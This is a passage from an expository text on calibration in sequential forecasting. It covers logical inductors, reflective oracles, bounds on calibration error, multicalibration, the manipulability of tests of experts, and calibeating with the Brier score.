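A forecast can also determine an outcome without anyone reacting to it, if the event is a fact about the forecast itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) covers this case in a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. In this theory, each probability is the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm that sets these prices is called a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk by using a strategy that a reasonably fast program can generate.

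Since these statements can describe computer programs, some describe the algorithm's own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents, so a share in it is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would profit at every price, just as Sceptic does on Dawid's sequence.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that a safe price exists, as in defensive forecasting. To price many sentences at once, they add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtract the number he would sell, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost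 nothing, so he can't gain.

A single combined trader can again stand in for all the others. A program can't always find the exact fixed point, but it can search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $1/2 on the first day, $1/4 on the second, $1/8 on the third and so on, for a total of at most $1.

Now suppose there is a new paradoxical sentence every day, each about its own price that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to 50 cents. If they fell below 49 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was 49 cents or less, reducing his order gradually to zero as the price rose to 49.5 cents. Every share he bought would be worth $1, so he would gain more than 50 cents on each and his profits would grow without limit. Similarly, a trader who sells above 51 cents rules out prices that exceed 51 cents infinitely often.

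The same holds for thresholds other than 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this same claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability for the claim rises above 80%, which makes the claim false. A logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such claims settle so close to 80% that no continuous trader can exploit the remaining difference. Each claim is still either true or false, depending on which side of 80% the exact probability falls, and the share of true claims keeps returning close to 80%.

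The continuity requirement means that traders see prices with only limited precision. Vovk and colleagues defended continuous tests in the same way, but the requirement seems easier to justify here because it restricts only the traders, and the paradoxical sentences may still have a sharp threshold. The main weakness is practical, since the guarantees concern the long run and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

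### Oracles that randomize

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves the same kind of paradox by randomizing. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. The paper's oracle takes a program M and a number p. M may consult the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle must answer yes if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

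Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would never output 1, so the correct answer would be no. If it always answered no, M would always output 1, so the correct answer would be yes. Answering yes 30% of the time fails too, because M would then output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. The oracle must answer yes exactly half the time, so that M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, the one case in which the oracle may randomize. If the threshold were 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 20% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer consistently for all such programs at once.

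M outputs 1 if the oracle answers no and 0 if it answers yes, and this jump is not smoothed. The paradox disappears because each answer is drawn afresh at random, so M can't predict it. If M consulted the oracle twice, it might get two different answers. A logical inductor, by contrast, publishes its price, and the sentence is true or false depending on that exact number. The inductor can publish the price because the traders' bets vary continuously with prices.

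Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to explain where the randomness in Nash equilibria comes from. Suppose two computer programs play matching pennies and can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Perfect prediction wouldn't help either, since whichever program was predicted to lose would switch its action. With the oracle, each program can query which of its two actions has the higher expected payoff. The oracle gives a definite answer if one is better and may randomize if they are equal. In matching pennies, the only consistent solution is for both programs to play heads half the time. More generally, the programs' choices always form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some possible oracle.

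The programs must know the game and all consult the same oracle, much as Foster and Hart's players must share a forecast. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies, and shows that some of the resulting strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. These strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be able to tell when that has happened.

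## How fast the calibration error can shrink

Continuous and randomized methods both eventually make the average calibration error small, but this can take a very long time. Theorists measure the speed by how the total error grows with the number of days T. If the total grows like T^c, the average error per day shrinks like T^(c − 1), so a smaller c means the average shrinks faster. These are the main results, ignoring constant factors.

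| Test and forecaster | Total error | After 1,000,000 days | Days until the average error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bins, deterministic forecasts | T/2 | 500,000 | never |
| Sharp bins, randomized forecasts, classical guarantee | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sharp bins, randomized forecasts, best guarantee in 2026 | T^0.6629 | 9,500 | 860,000 |
| Sharp bins, lower bound for every forecaster | T^0.5439 | 1,800 | 24,000 |
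| Fuzzy bins, deterministic forecasts, guarantee and lower bound | √T | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For a daily weather forecaster, 10,000 days are about 27 years and a million days are more than 2,700 years.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Foster and Vohra's randomized method has the exponent 2/3, and Hart's minimax proof shows why. With m permitted forecasts, rounding adds at most T/(2m) to the total calibration error, and chance adds at most √(mT)/2. A finer grid reduces the error from rounding but increases the error from chance, as these figures for a million days show.

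| Permitted forecasts m | Rounding | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,600 | 51,600 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,800 | 16,300 |

The two error terms are equal at m = T^(1/3), and their sum is then on the order of T^(2/3). Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, finds the same balance in Foster's 1999 method, where the √(mT) term comes from learning from past errors.

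The neighbouring-forecasts rule is much easier to run, and its bound is only slightly worse. If the forecaster chooses the best grid for T days, the bound from Foster and Hart's proof grows like T^(2/3) times the cube root of ln T. With 32 grid steps, the bound is about 27,000 after a million days.

### Why honesty is not the best policy

For a long time the best lower bound was √T, which comes from the random error in forecasting a fair coin. Qiao and Valiant (2020) were the first to improve on this, in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*. They began with a sequence that is bad for honest forecasters, who always state the true chance of rain or something very close to it.

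Suppose a million days are divided into 100 periods of 10,000 days, and the chance of rain is 1% in the first period, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who honestly reports these chances uses 100 bins, and random variation in the weather gives her a total error of about 3,100 on average. If she instead says 50.5% every day, she uses only one bin, in which the early deficit of rain cancels the later surplus. Her expected error is only about 330, although her forecasts are nearly useless.

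Nature can exploit this by changing its plan. After the first 250,000 days, it has rained on about 32,500 days, while her forecasts implied 126,250, a gap of nearly 94,000. If Nature keeps every remaining day dry, the gap can never shrink. In general, whenever the total error reaches some level B, at least half of it comes from bins where it rained more than forecast, or at least half from bins where it rained less. Nature can preserve that half by making it rain every day from then on in the first case, or by keeping every day dry in the second. Qiao and Valiant call this early stopping.

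A forecaster can also cover up old errors. Suppose that a fair coin decides the weather for 1,000 days, followed by 1,000 wet days and then 1,000 dry days. She says 50% during the coin tosses and it rains on 480 days, 20 too few. If she keeps saying 50% for the first 40 wet days, her record at 50% becomes 520 wet days out of 1,040, which is exactly half. If it had rained on 520 of the first 1,000 days, she could have said 50% on 40 of the dry days instead. In either case, she can forecast the other days correctly and finish with no calibration error.

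Nature can stop the forecaster from cancelling an old error by choosing later chances of rain for which repeating the old forecast would make the error worse. If it has rained too often after forecasts of 50%, Nature moves to a 75% chance, so forecasting 50% again would only add to the surplus. Depending on the error at 75%, the next chance is 62.5% or 87.5%, and so on. This "sidestepping" makes every error permanent, but each step halves the range of chances that Nature can still use. After about 20 steps in a million-day game, the remaining chances are so close together that the forecaster can put them all in one bin while adding almost no error. Used alone, the method therefore improves the √T bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

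### The sign-preservation game

Nature can do better if it lets the forecaster cancel some errors. To find out how many errors Nature can preserve, Qiao and Valiant invented a game played on a row of empty cells. In each round, one player, whom later papers call the pointer, chooses an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it. Each new sign removes every plus to its right and every minus to its left. The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs left on the board, and the labeler tries to minimize it.

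Each cell represents a chance of rain, with higher chances further to the right, and each round represents a period of days with the chance in the pointer's cell. A plus means it rained too often for the forecasts made in that period, and a minus means too seldom. The forecaster can offset a surplus of rainy days among the 50% forecasts only when the true chance is below 50%, so a plus disappears when the pointer moves to its left.

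On a board of seven cells, the pointer can guarantee that three signs survive after three rounds. He starts with cell 4, then moves right to cell 6 if the labeler writes a plus, or left to cell 2 if she writes a minus. Suppose she writes a plus in cell 4 and then a minus in cell 6. He then chooses cell 5, which is to the right of the plus and to the left of the minus, so both survive. This is the same sidestepping strategy as before, and it needs 255 cells to preserve eight signs.

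If the game has r rounds, each period has T/r days, and luck leaves an error of about √(T/r) in each. If S signs survive, the total calibration error is about S × √(T/r), which is more than √T when S is larger than √r. Qiao and Valiant combine copies of the eight-round strategy so that, on a board of 255^k cells, at least 4.5^k signs survive 8^k rounds. Since 4.5 is larger than √8, the error grows faster than √T. But the board cannot be too large for the number of days, because the cells would then be so close together that the forecaster could misstate the chance of rain by a cell or more while adding little error. With the best balance between board size and number of days, the exponent of T is just over 0.528.

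*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised the exponent of the lower bound to 0.54389. Its Nature is oblivious, meaning it chooses outcomes without seeing the forecasts, whereas Qiao and Valiant's reacts to them. Qiao and Valiant had conjectured that Nature could replace its reactions with random choices and still force an error that grows faster than √T.

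### Getting below 2/3

Dagan and colleagues also used a variant of this game to study how well the forecaster can do. In the variant, the pointer may reuse a cell whose sign has been removed, and the labeler may choose which of the removable signs to remove. They proved that 2/3 is the best possible exponent if, on boards of every size n, the pointer can make a fixed share of n signs survive n rounds. If the number of survivors grows only like n^(1 − ε) for some positive ε, the forecaster can achieve an exponent below 2/3.

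They showed that the labeler can keep the number of surviving signs down to n^(1 − ε). She divides the board into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on. Whenever the pointer moves from the left half to the right, every minus in the left half disappears, and when he moves back, every plus in the right half disappears. He loses many signs if he changes sides often, so he does best to finish with one half before turning to the other. If he finishes with the left half first, he loses its minuses but keeps its pluses. The labeler then writes more minuses and fewer pluses in the right half, so that neither sign becomes too common on the whole board.

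To turn this into forecasts, assume, as in Hart's proof, that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. She first checks whether today's chance lets her reduce an old error. If not, she misstates the chance slightly, in the direction given by the labeler's sign. Suppose the chance is 43% and the cell covers 40% to 50%. After a plus she says 40%, so each such day adds an expected surplus of 0.03 wet days at 40%. If the chance later falls to 30%, she can say 40% again, and each such day removes an expected 0.1 wet days from the surplus. Because she can cancel many of these deliberate errors, she can use fewer different forecasts than an honest forecaster, and random variation then adds less to her calibration error. The surviving signs correspond to errors that she can never cancel.

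Dagan and colleagues did not calculate how far below 2/3 this brings the exponent. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson obtained an exponent of 0.662942288, using a simpler strategy for the labeler and a more efficient way of turning that strategy into forecasts. On a board of n cells, their labeler leaves at most about n^0.966 signs after n rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 85 signs when n is 100 and 620,000 when n is a million.

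The practical gain is therefore tiny. After a million days, the new bound is about 5% lower than the old one, and it would take more than 10⁸⁰ days to fall to half the old one. The result matters mainly because it shows that T^(2/3) is not a natural limit. The true exponent for sharp bins lies between 0.54389 and 0.662942288, so at a million days the new bound is still about five times the lower bound.

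This lower bound does not apply to a forecaster who may announce two neighbouring values, as in Gupta and Ramdas's game. With about 700 ranges, her deterministic rule has a total error of at most about 1,400 after a million days.

### Smooth calibration needs fewer days

With fuzzy bins, the K29 rule keeps the error in every bin below √T without randomization. Ji and Gu describe a similar guarantee for another deterministic method, Almost-One-Step-Ahead. For any sequence of weather, its forecasts are within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated series. After a million days, changing the forecasts by an average of about 0.002 per day would be enough to make them perfectly calibrated.

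Until November 2026, it was unclear whether a forecaster could do much better than this. The usual measure, the smooth calibration error, is the largest total of w(p) × (y − p) over all days, as in weak calibration, but for weight functions w that lie between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Against a fair coin, the forecaster can make this error grow more slowly than √T or any other positive power of T. If it has rained more often than forecast, she can say 51% or 52% for a while, which gradually cancels the surplus, and weights with such a gentle slope barely distinguish these forecasts from 50%. By combining the coin with early stopping, Qiao and Zheng proved a lower bound of T^(1/3) in 2024, or about 100 after a million days. Gopalan and Hu's 2025 survey still lists this as the best lower bound.

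Ji and Gu raised it to √T, developing some of the proof ideas with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Their Nature makes rain more likely when there has already been too much of it. Let S be the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. In a million-day game, the chance of rain is

1/2 + S/1,333.

If S ever reaches 333, Nature makes it rain every day from then on, and if S reaches −333, it never rains again. Either way, S can't return towards zero, so the forecaster ends with a smooth error of at least 333.

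She can try to keep S small, but this now adds more error. When S is 100, the chance of rain is 57.5%, so she has to forecast more than that, say 60%, to bring S down. A judge can detect this with the weight function w(p) = 1/2 − p, because her forecast adds an expected (−0.1) × (−0.025) = 0.0025 to the weighted error. With a fair coin, overstating the chance by the same 2.5 percentage points would mean forecasting 52.5%, which would add only a quarter as much. Over many days, either S reaches the limit or these amounts add up to an error of order √T.

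This lower bound also covers randomized forecasters, even if Nature has to fix the whole sequence of outcomes in advance, so randomization can't improve the exponent for smooth calibration. The constants are less certain, and Ji and Gu's bound of 9√T/155 is only about 58 after a million days.

Randomization is still necessary for sharp bins and for calibration decision loss. This loss is the most that anyone who takes the forecasts at face value, and whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, could have gained by correcting the forecasts in hindsight. A deterministic rule fails on this measure for Dawid's sequence, but Gopalan and Hu report that a randomized rule can keep the total loss to about √T × log T. So the slow rate for sharp bins comes from having to make the errors small in every bin separately, not from randomization in general.

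### Calibration in many groups at once

A judge may also want forecasts to be calibrated within particular groups of days, such as Mondays or days with low air pressure. Computer scientists call this multicalibration and measure its error as the largest calibration error within any group. The groups work like the selection rules of earlier sections and may depend on the forecast itself. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that the exponent 2/3 is the best possible here, even with only three groups that don't overlap.

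In the proof, Nature tells the forecaster the true chance of rain every day. These chances cycle through a grid of values between 25% and 75%. The proof sorts the days into three groups, according to whether her forecast is clearly above the true chance, clearly below it, or close to it.

With these groups, she can no longer offset old errors with new ones. Suppose that it has rained too often after forecasts of 45%, and the chance today is 40%. Under ordinary calibration, she could say 45% to reduce the surplus. With the groups, that forecast puts today among the days when her forecast was too high. The expected errors on those days all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. If she stays honest instead, she needs about T^(1/3) different forecasts, and luck alone then gives her an error of order T^(2/3).

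Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than ordinary calibration, for which a forecaster can achieve an exponent below 2/3. The known difference is small, 10,000 versus 9,500 after a million days. If someone found a forecaster that achieved the lower bound for ordinary calibration, the difference would grow to more than a factor of five.

The difference disappears if the number of groups is fixed and no group depends on the forecast, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of her method for each combination of groups. It returns when the number of groups grows with the length of the game. The January paper proves a lower bound of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, with about (log T)³ groups that depend only on the information available before the forecast. For a million days, that is several thousand groups.

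### The work behind each forecast

For a single yes-or-no event, both workarounds need very little computation. A deterministic forecaster can locate her forecast to within a millionth by halving the range of possible forecasts about 20 times, and a randomized one only has to find two neighbouring forecasts and calculate one ratio.

Getting below T^(2/3) is much harder. Dagan and colleagues rely on Hart's minimax argument, and so do Dai and Fishelson, so neither group gives a fast way to run its rules. Zhang found an efficient method in July 2026. In it, the forecaster estimates each day's chance of rain and uses the estimate in Dagan and colleagues' procedure as if it were the true chance. A second procedure, based on Blackwell's theorem, corrects for the difference between the estimates and the actual weather.

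"Efficient" here means that the number of steps grows only as a power of T, about T^(7/2) × log T. For a million days, that is roughly 2 × 10²² steps, again ignoring constants. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need more than 600,000 years. The method's error bound also has the unspecified exponent from Dagan and colleagues, not the explicit one that Dai and Fishelson found later.

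Even the basic methods need a lot of computation when there are many kinds of weather. The deterministic forecaster's fixed point becomes hard to find, and the randomized forecaster's linear program becomes enormous. If the randomized forecaster uses steps of 10%, she has 11 possible forecasts for two kinds of weather, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. With steps of 1%, she has more than four trillion possible forecasts for ten kinds of weather.

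A larger grid also requires more days, because the error due to chance grows with the square root of the number of forecasts in use. With ten kinds of weather and steps of 10%, reducing this error to 0.1 per day would take about nine million days. Methods from 2025 avoid this exponential growth. For a fixed tolerance, the number of days they need grows only as a power of the number of kinds of weather. But the exponent is proportional to one over the square of the tolerance, so it is of order 100 for a tolerance of 0.1.

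## What guaranteed calibration is worth

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run by using the neighbouring-forecasts rule, which needs only past forecasts and outcomes. A good calibration record therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

Vovk and Shafer suggest calling their own method's forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future", because the method succeeds whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart make the same point with the word "backcasting". Vovk and Shafer add that calling a sequence random with unknown probabilities conveys very little, since someone can produce suitable probabilities for any sequence as it unfolds. A theory that gives all its probabilities before the first day is more informative, because the weather can refute it.

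Poor calibration is more revealing than good calibration. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. The website FiveThirtyEight did much better, giving a 10% chance to 107,962 events, of which 9% happened. Foster and Hart say a record like FiveThirtyEight's shouldn't surprise us, because calibration is easy to achieve for yes-or-no events. But the easy methods need prompt feedback. A pundit who makes all her ten-year forecasts before any outcome is known can't use new errors to cancel old ones, so good calibration would be more impressive in her case.

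### Passing a test without knowledge

Many other tests have the same weakness. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys a problem in which the forecaster knows how the judge will test her but may know nothing else. The judge wants a test that a forecaster who states the true probabilities will pass at least 95% of the time. Such a test is called manipulable if an ignorant forecaster has a randomized rule that gives her a chance of about 95% or more of passing on every sequence of weather.

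A one-day test can hardly fail anyone. If the judge failed a forecaster who said 50% whenever it rained, he would fail her half the time even if 50% was the true probability. Over five days, a forecaster who says 50% every day gives each possible sequence a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, so the judge may fail her if all five days are wet. He must still pass a forecaster who says 55% every day on that sequence, because she gives it a probability of 5.03%, although he may fail her on some other sequence. An ignorant forecaster can choose her forecasting rule at random so that no sequence gives her a high chance of failing.

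Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that she can do this for every test that ends after a fixed number of days. His proof is Hart's minimax argument, except that a forecaster who knew Nature's plan would now pass at least 95% of the time by stating its probabilities, because the test passes true probabilities that often. Drawing the test at random from a list of good tests doesn't help the judge, because the random draw is also a good test. She only needs to know the list and the odds of each test being drawn.

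Other authors removed the time limit. Ehud Lehrer's 2001 result covers a judge who randomly draws a selection rule that depends only on past weather. Lehrer's forecaster doesn't need to randomize, because this judge never sorts days by their forecasts and so has no sharp boundary for Nature to exploit. Olszewski and Sandroni covered tests that can fail a forecaster on any day but may need infinitely many days to pass her. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to essentially every test that uses only the daily forecasts and the outcomes. He found an exception using the axiom of choice, but it is too irregular to use in practice. His proof, unlike Lehrer's, doesn't give a way to find the forecaster's rule.

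### Tests that catch an ignorant forecaster

In 2006 Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg avoided this problem by requiring more than daily forecasts. Before the first day, their forecaster must state a complete theory, which is a probability distribution over all infinite sequences of weather. For each theory, the judge chooses a set of sequences that has probability one if the theory is true but is meagre ("negligible" in the topological sense that Belot used). The forecaster passes if the actual weather belongs to this set. If the theory is that a fair coin decides the weather, the judge could choose the sequences in which the frequency of rain tends to 1/2.

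An ignorant forecaster might draw her theory at random from a numbered list. The sets for all the theories on the list together still form a meagre set, so on a typical sequence she fails whichever theory she draws. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that she can beat the original test by drawing from a continuum of theories instead. Dekel and Feinberg also had a stricter test that no draw can beat, but its construction assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed such a test without this assumption.

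These tests may take far too long to be useful. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that under any test that passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can very probably avoid rejection for as many days as she likes. If she chooses a million days, she can treat the test as if it ended then, and the minimax argument applies. Even an endless record doesn't fully solve the problem, because the sequences on which she fails can be topologically typical and still have a very small probability, as in Belot's dispute with the Bayesians.

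A judge can instead exclude some theories in advance, at the risk of excluding the true one. This doesn't always help. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can still delay rejection if the judge allows only exchangeable theories, where the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues found a restriction that works. The judge allows only theories that a forecaster could learn from data, and requires her to name a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply.

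Another defence is to use a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only with a great deal of computation. In a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra, the 0s and 1s can encode a large number followed by its factors. The judge fails any forecaster who gave the correct factors a low probability if they then appear. Such a sequence is easy to generate by choosing the factors first and multiplying them. But an ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number herself, which is impractical if factoring is as hard as it must be for many encryption systems to be secure.

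Having a second forecaster also helps. Feinberg and Colin Stewart check whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the other made a particular forecast. If rain alternates with dry weather, a forecaster who always says 50% passes an ordinary calibration test. But she fails their test against a rival who predicts every day correctly, because it always rains on the days when the rival says 100%, and she still says 50%. The rival passes. The method needs an informed rival, however. Foster and Vohra report that if nobody knows the truth, several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test.

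### Short records reward misreporting

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that a calibration score can give a forecaster a reason to misreport, even if she knows the chance for each day. Over a short period, she can improve her expected score by reporting the average chance for a large group of days, because that average is easier to match than the separate chances.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 90% on five of the next ten days and 10% on the other five. If she reports these probabilities, random variation in the weather gives her an expected calibration error of about 1.18. If she says 50% every day, the expected error is only about 0.65, because errors from all ten days can cancel within a single bin. She therefore gets a better expected score by not revealing which days are likely to be rainy.

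The temptation fades as the record grows, since the average calibration error tends to zero either way. But a long record doesn't reward her for the more informative forecasts either. The Brier score does, even over ten days. If the true chance of rain is q and she says p, her expected score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when p = q. In the example, her expected Brier score is 0.09 if she is honest and 0.25 if she says 50% every day. A score like this, for which stating the true probability is always optimal, is called proper.

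### Acting on a forecast at face value

The main reply to these objections is that calibration is useful to people who rely on forecasts, regardless of what we can infer from it about the forecaster. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears a rain forecast on arriving in a strange city. If she knows that the forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the city's past forecasts. A more timid traveller can use the same forecasts with a threshold of 20%.

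Suppose the first traveller loses 7 if she carries an umbrella and 10 if she gets soaked. If the chance of rain is p, her expected loss without an umbrella is 10 × p. She should carry one when this is more than 7, which gives the threshold of 70%. Here are her losses on 300 days with perfectly calibrated forecasts.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Loss with umbrella | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
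| 10% | 100 | 10 | 700 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 700 | 400 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 700 | 800 |

She loses 100 + 400 + 700 = 1,200 by following her rule, compared with 2,100 if she always carried an umbrella and 1,300 if she never did. The timid traveller loses only 2 each time she carries an umbrella, so she also takes it on the 40% days. She loses 500 in total, compared with 600 if she always carried it and 1,300 if she never did.

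If it had rained on only 60 of the days with an 80% forecast, the first traveller would still have carried her umbrella on all of them, at a cost of 700. Leaving it at home would have cost 600, so correcting the forecast would have saved her 100. Such a correction can never save her more than 10 times the calibration error. A wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision only if the forecast and the true frequency lie on opposite sides of her threshold. The frequency is then closer to the threshold than to the forecast, so the mistake costs her at most 10 times the gap between forecast and frequency a day.

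If a forecaster guarantees an average calibration error of 0.05, the traveller's avoidable loss is therefore at most 0.5 a day. She also loses at most 0.5 a day more than she would by always carrying an umbrella or never carrying one, whichever turns out better. This holds even if the forecaster is ignorant, although an ignorant forecaster can't promise that she will do much better than the better of those two policies. The calculation requires sharp bins. If calibration is guaranteed only for fuzzy bins, a traveller with a strict threshold can do much worse, as she did on Dawid's sequence.

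Calibration also lets an organization separate forecasting from decision-making. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was not calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the company lost money until the team stopped ordering extra. If both models had been calibrated, the company would have benefited from the new one immediately.

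### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score can tell a calibrated expert from a calibrated novice because it includes refinement as well as calibration. In a bin with forecast p where the event happened with frequency f, the average squared error is

f × (1 − f) + (p − f)².

The first term is refinement and the second is calibration. Here are both terms for the three forecasters from the earlier example, where it rains only on odd days.

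| Forecast on odd / even days | Refinement | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

A judge who looks only at calibration ranks the third forecaster last, although that forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly and the second doesn't separate them at all. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score. But a judge still needs something to compare the score with. In a desert, anyone can get a nearly perfect score by always forecasting 0, and where rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even the best forecaster scores about 0.25.

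### Calibeating

The third forecaster could become calibrated by switching to the neighbouring-forecasts rule, but that rule would ignore what she knows about odd and even days. Foster and Hart show that she doesn't have to choose between calibration and that knowledge. They define "calibeating" another forecaster as achieving a Brier score that is lower than that forecaster's by at least the calibration part of that forecaster's score, which makes the new score no higher than the refinement part.

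This is easy in hindsight, because you can relabel each bin with its actual frequency of rain. It is almost as easy in real time. Each day, you can look up the earlier days on which the other forecaster gave the same forecast as today, and forecast the frequency of rain on those days.

The calibeater does better than the forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. On each of the first two days, she has no past outcomes for that day's forecast, so she says 50% and gets a squared error of 0.25. From then on she says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days and makes no more errors. After 100 days her Brier score is 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the original forecaster.

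The method works for every sequence of weather, even if the frequencies never settle down. Suppose today is the nth day in a bin, the frequency of rain there was f before today, and today's outcome is y. The calibeater's squared error is (y − f)². The bin's total variation, which determines its refinement, grows by

(1 − 1/n) × (y − f)².

The calibeater therefore falls behind by at most 1/n today, and at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about ln n + 1, over all the days in the bin. If the other forecaster uses eleven different forecasts over 10,000 days, the calibeater's Brier score is at most 0.0112 above that forecaster's refinement. But she can learn nothing from a forecaster who never repeats a forecast.

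This rule is deterministic, so it can't guarantee calibration in sharp bins. If the other forecaster says 50% every day, for example, the calibeater announces the frequency of rain so far. That is almost Laplace's rule, which is badly calibrated when 1,000 dry days follow 1,000 wet ones. Foster and Hart therefore also give a randomized rule that calibeats the other forecaster and is itself calibrated. They have another deterministic rule, but it is calibrated only in fuzzy bins.

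Calibration amounts to calibeating oneself, because a forecaster whose Brier score is no higher than her own refinement must have a calibration part of zero. To achieve this by the simple method, she would need a forecast equal to the past frequency of rain on the days she made that same forecast. Often no such forecast exists, so she chooses at random between nearby forecasts, as in the neighbouring-forecasts rule.

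The simple method can also combine several forecasters by sorting days according to the combination of forecasts they gave. Suppose two forecasters each say 40% on some days and 60% on others, and it rains exactly when they disagree. Each forecaster may be useless alone, but their forecasts together predict the weather perfectly, and the calibeater soon learns the pattern. But with many forecasters, there are so many combinations that she needs a very long record.

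### Other scores and other decisions

The Brier score is one of many proper scores, and people who face different losses care about different ones. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the calibration guarantee holds for every proper score with bounded penalties. The calibration part of any such score is at most a constant times the square root of the calibration part of the Brier score, so it tends to zero whenever the Brier score's does. In decision problems like the traveller's, the calibration part equals the loss she could have avoided by correcting the forecasts in hindsight. Calibration therefore leaves every such user with almost no avoidable loss in the long run.

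Calibeating doesn't carry over in the same way. In Foster and Hart's counterexample, one forecaster says 20% on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on five others, four of which are wet. Her Brier score is 0.16. Over the same ten days, a second forecaster says 0% on two of the dry days, 100% on two of the wet days, and 50% on the remaining six, three of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.15.

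Suppose a traveller loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 2 by getting soaked, so she carries it when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. With the first forecaster, she leaves it at home on the 20% days and gets soaked once, losing 2, and carries it on the five 80% days, losing 5, for a total of 7. With the second, she loses nothing on the 0% days, 2 on the 100% days, and 6 on the 50% days whether or not she carries it, for a total of 8, even though the second forecaster has the better Brier score.

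Foster and Hart solve this problem with "complete calibeating". The new forecaster must be calibrated on all the days when she makes a given forecast, and also on each group of those days when the old forecaster said the same thing. Suppose the old forecaster said 20% on the two 0% days and 80% on the two 100% days. The six 50% days then split into three when the old forecaster said 20%, one of them wet, and three when the old forecaster said 80%, two of them wet. A complete calibeater would say 33% on the first three and 67% on the others. That lowers the Brier score to 0.133 and the traveller's loss to 7.

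Once a forecaster achieves this, no user with bounded losses can gain in the long run by also consulting the old forecasts. The simple calibeating rule works for every proper score whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper score. It gives no guarantee to a traveller with a strict threshold, because her losses jump at that threshold. Complete calibeating covers her, but it includes ordinary calibration, so the forecaster has to randomize to guarantee it on every sequence.
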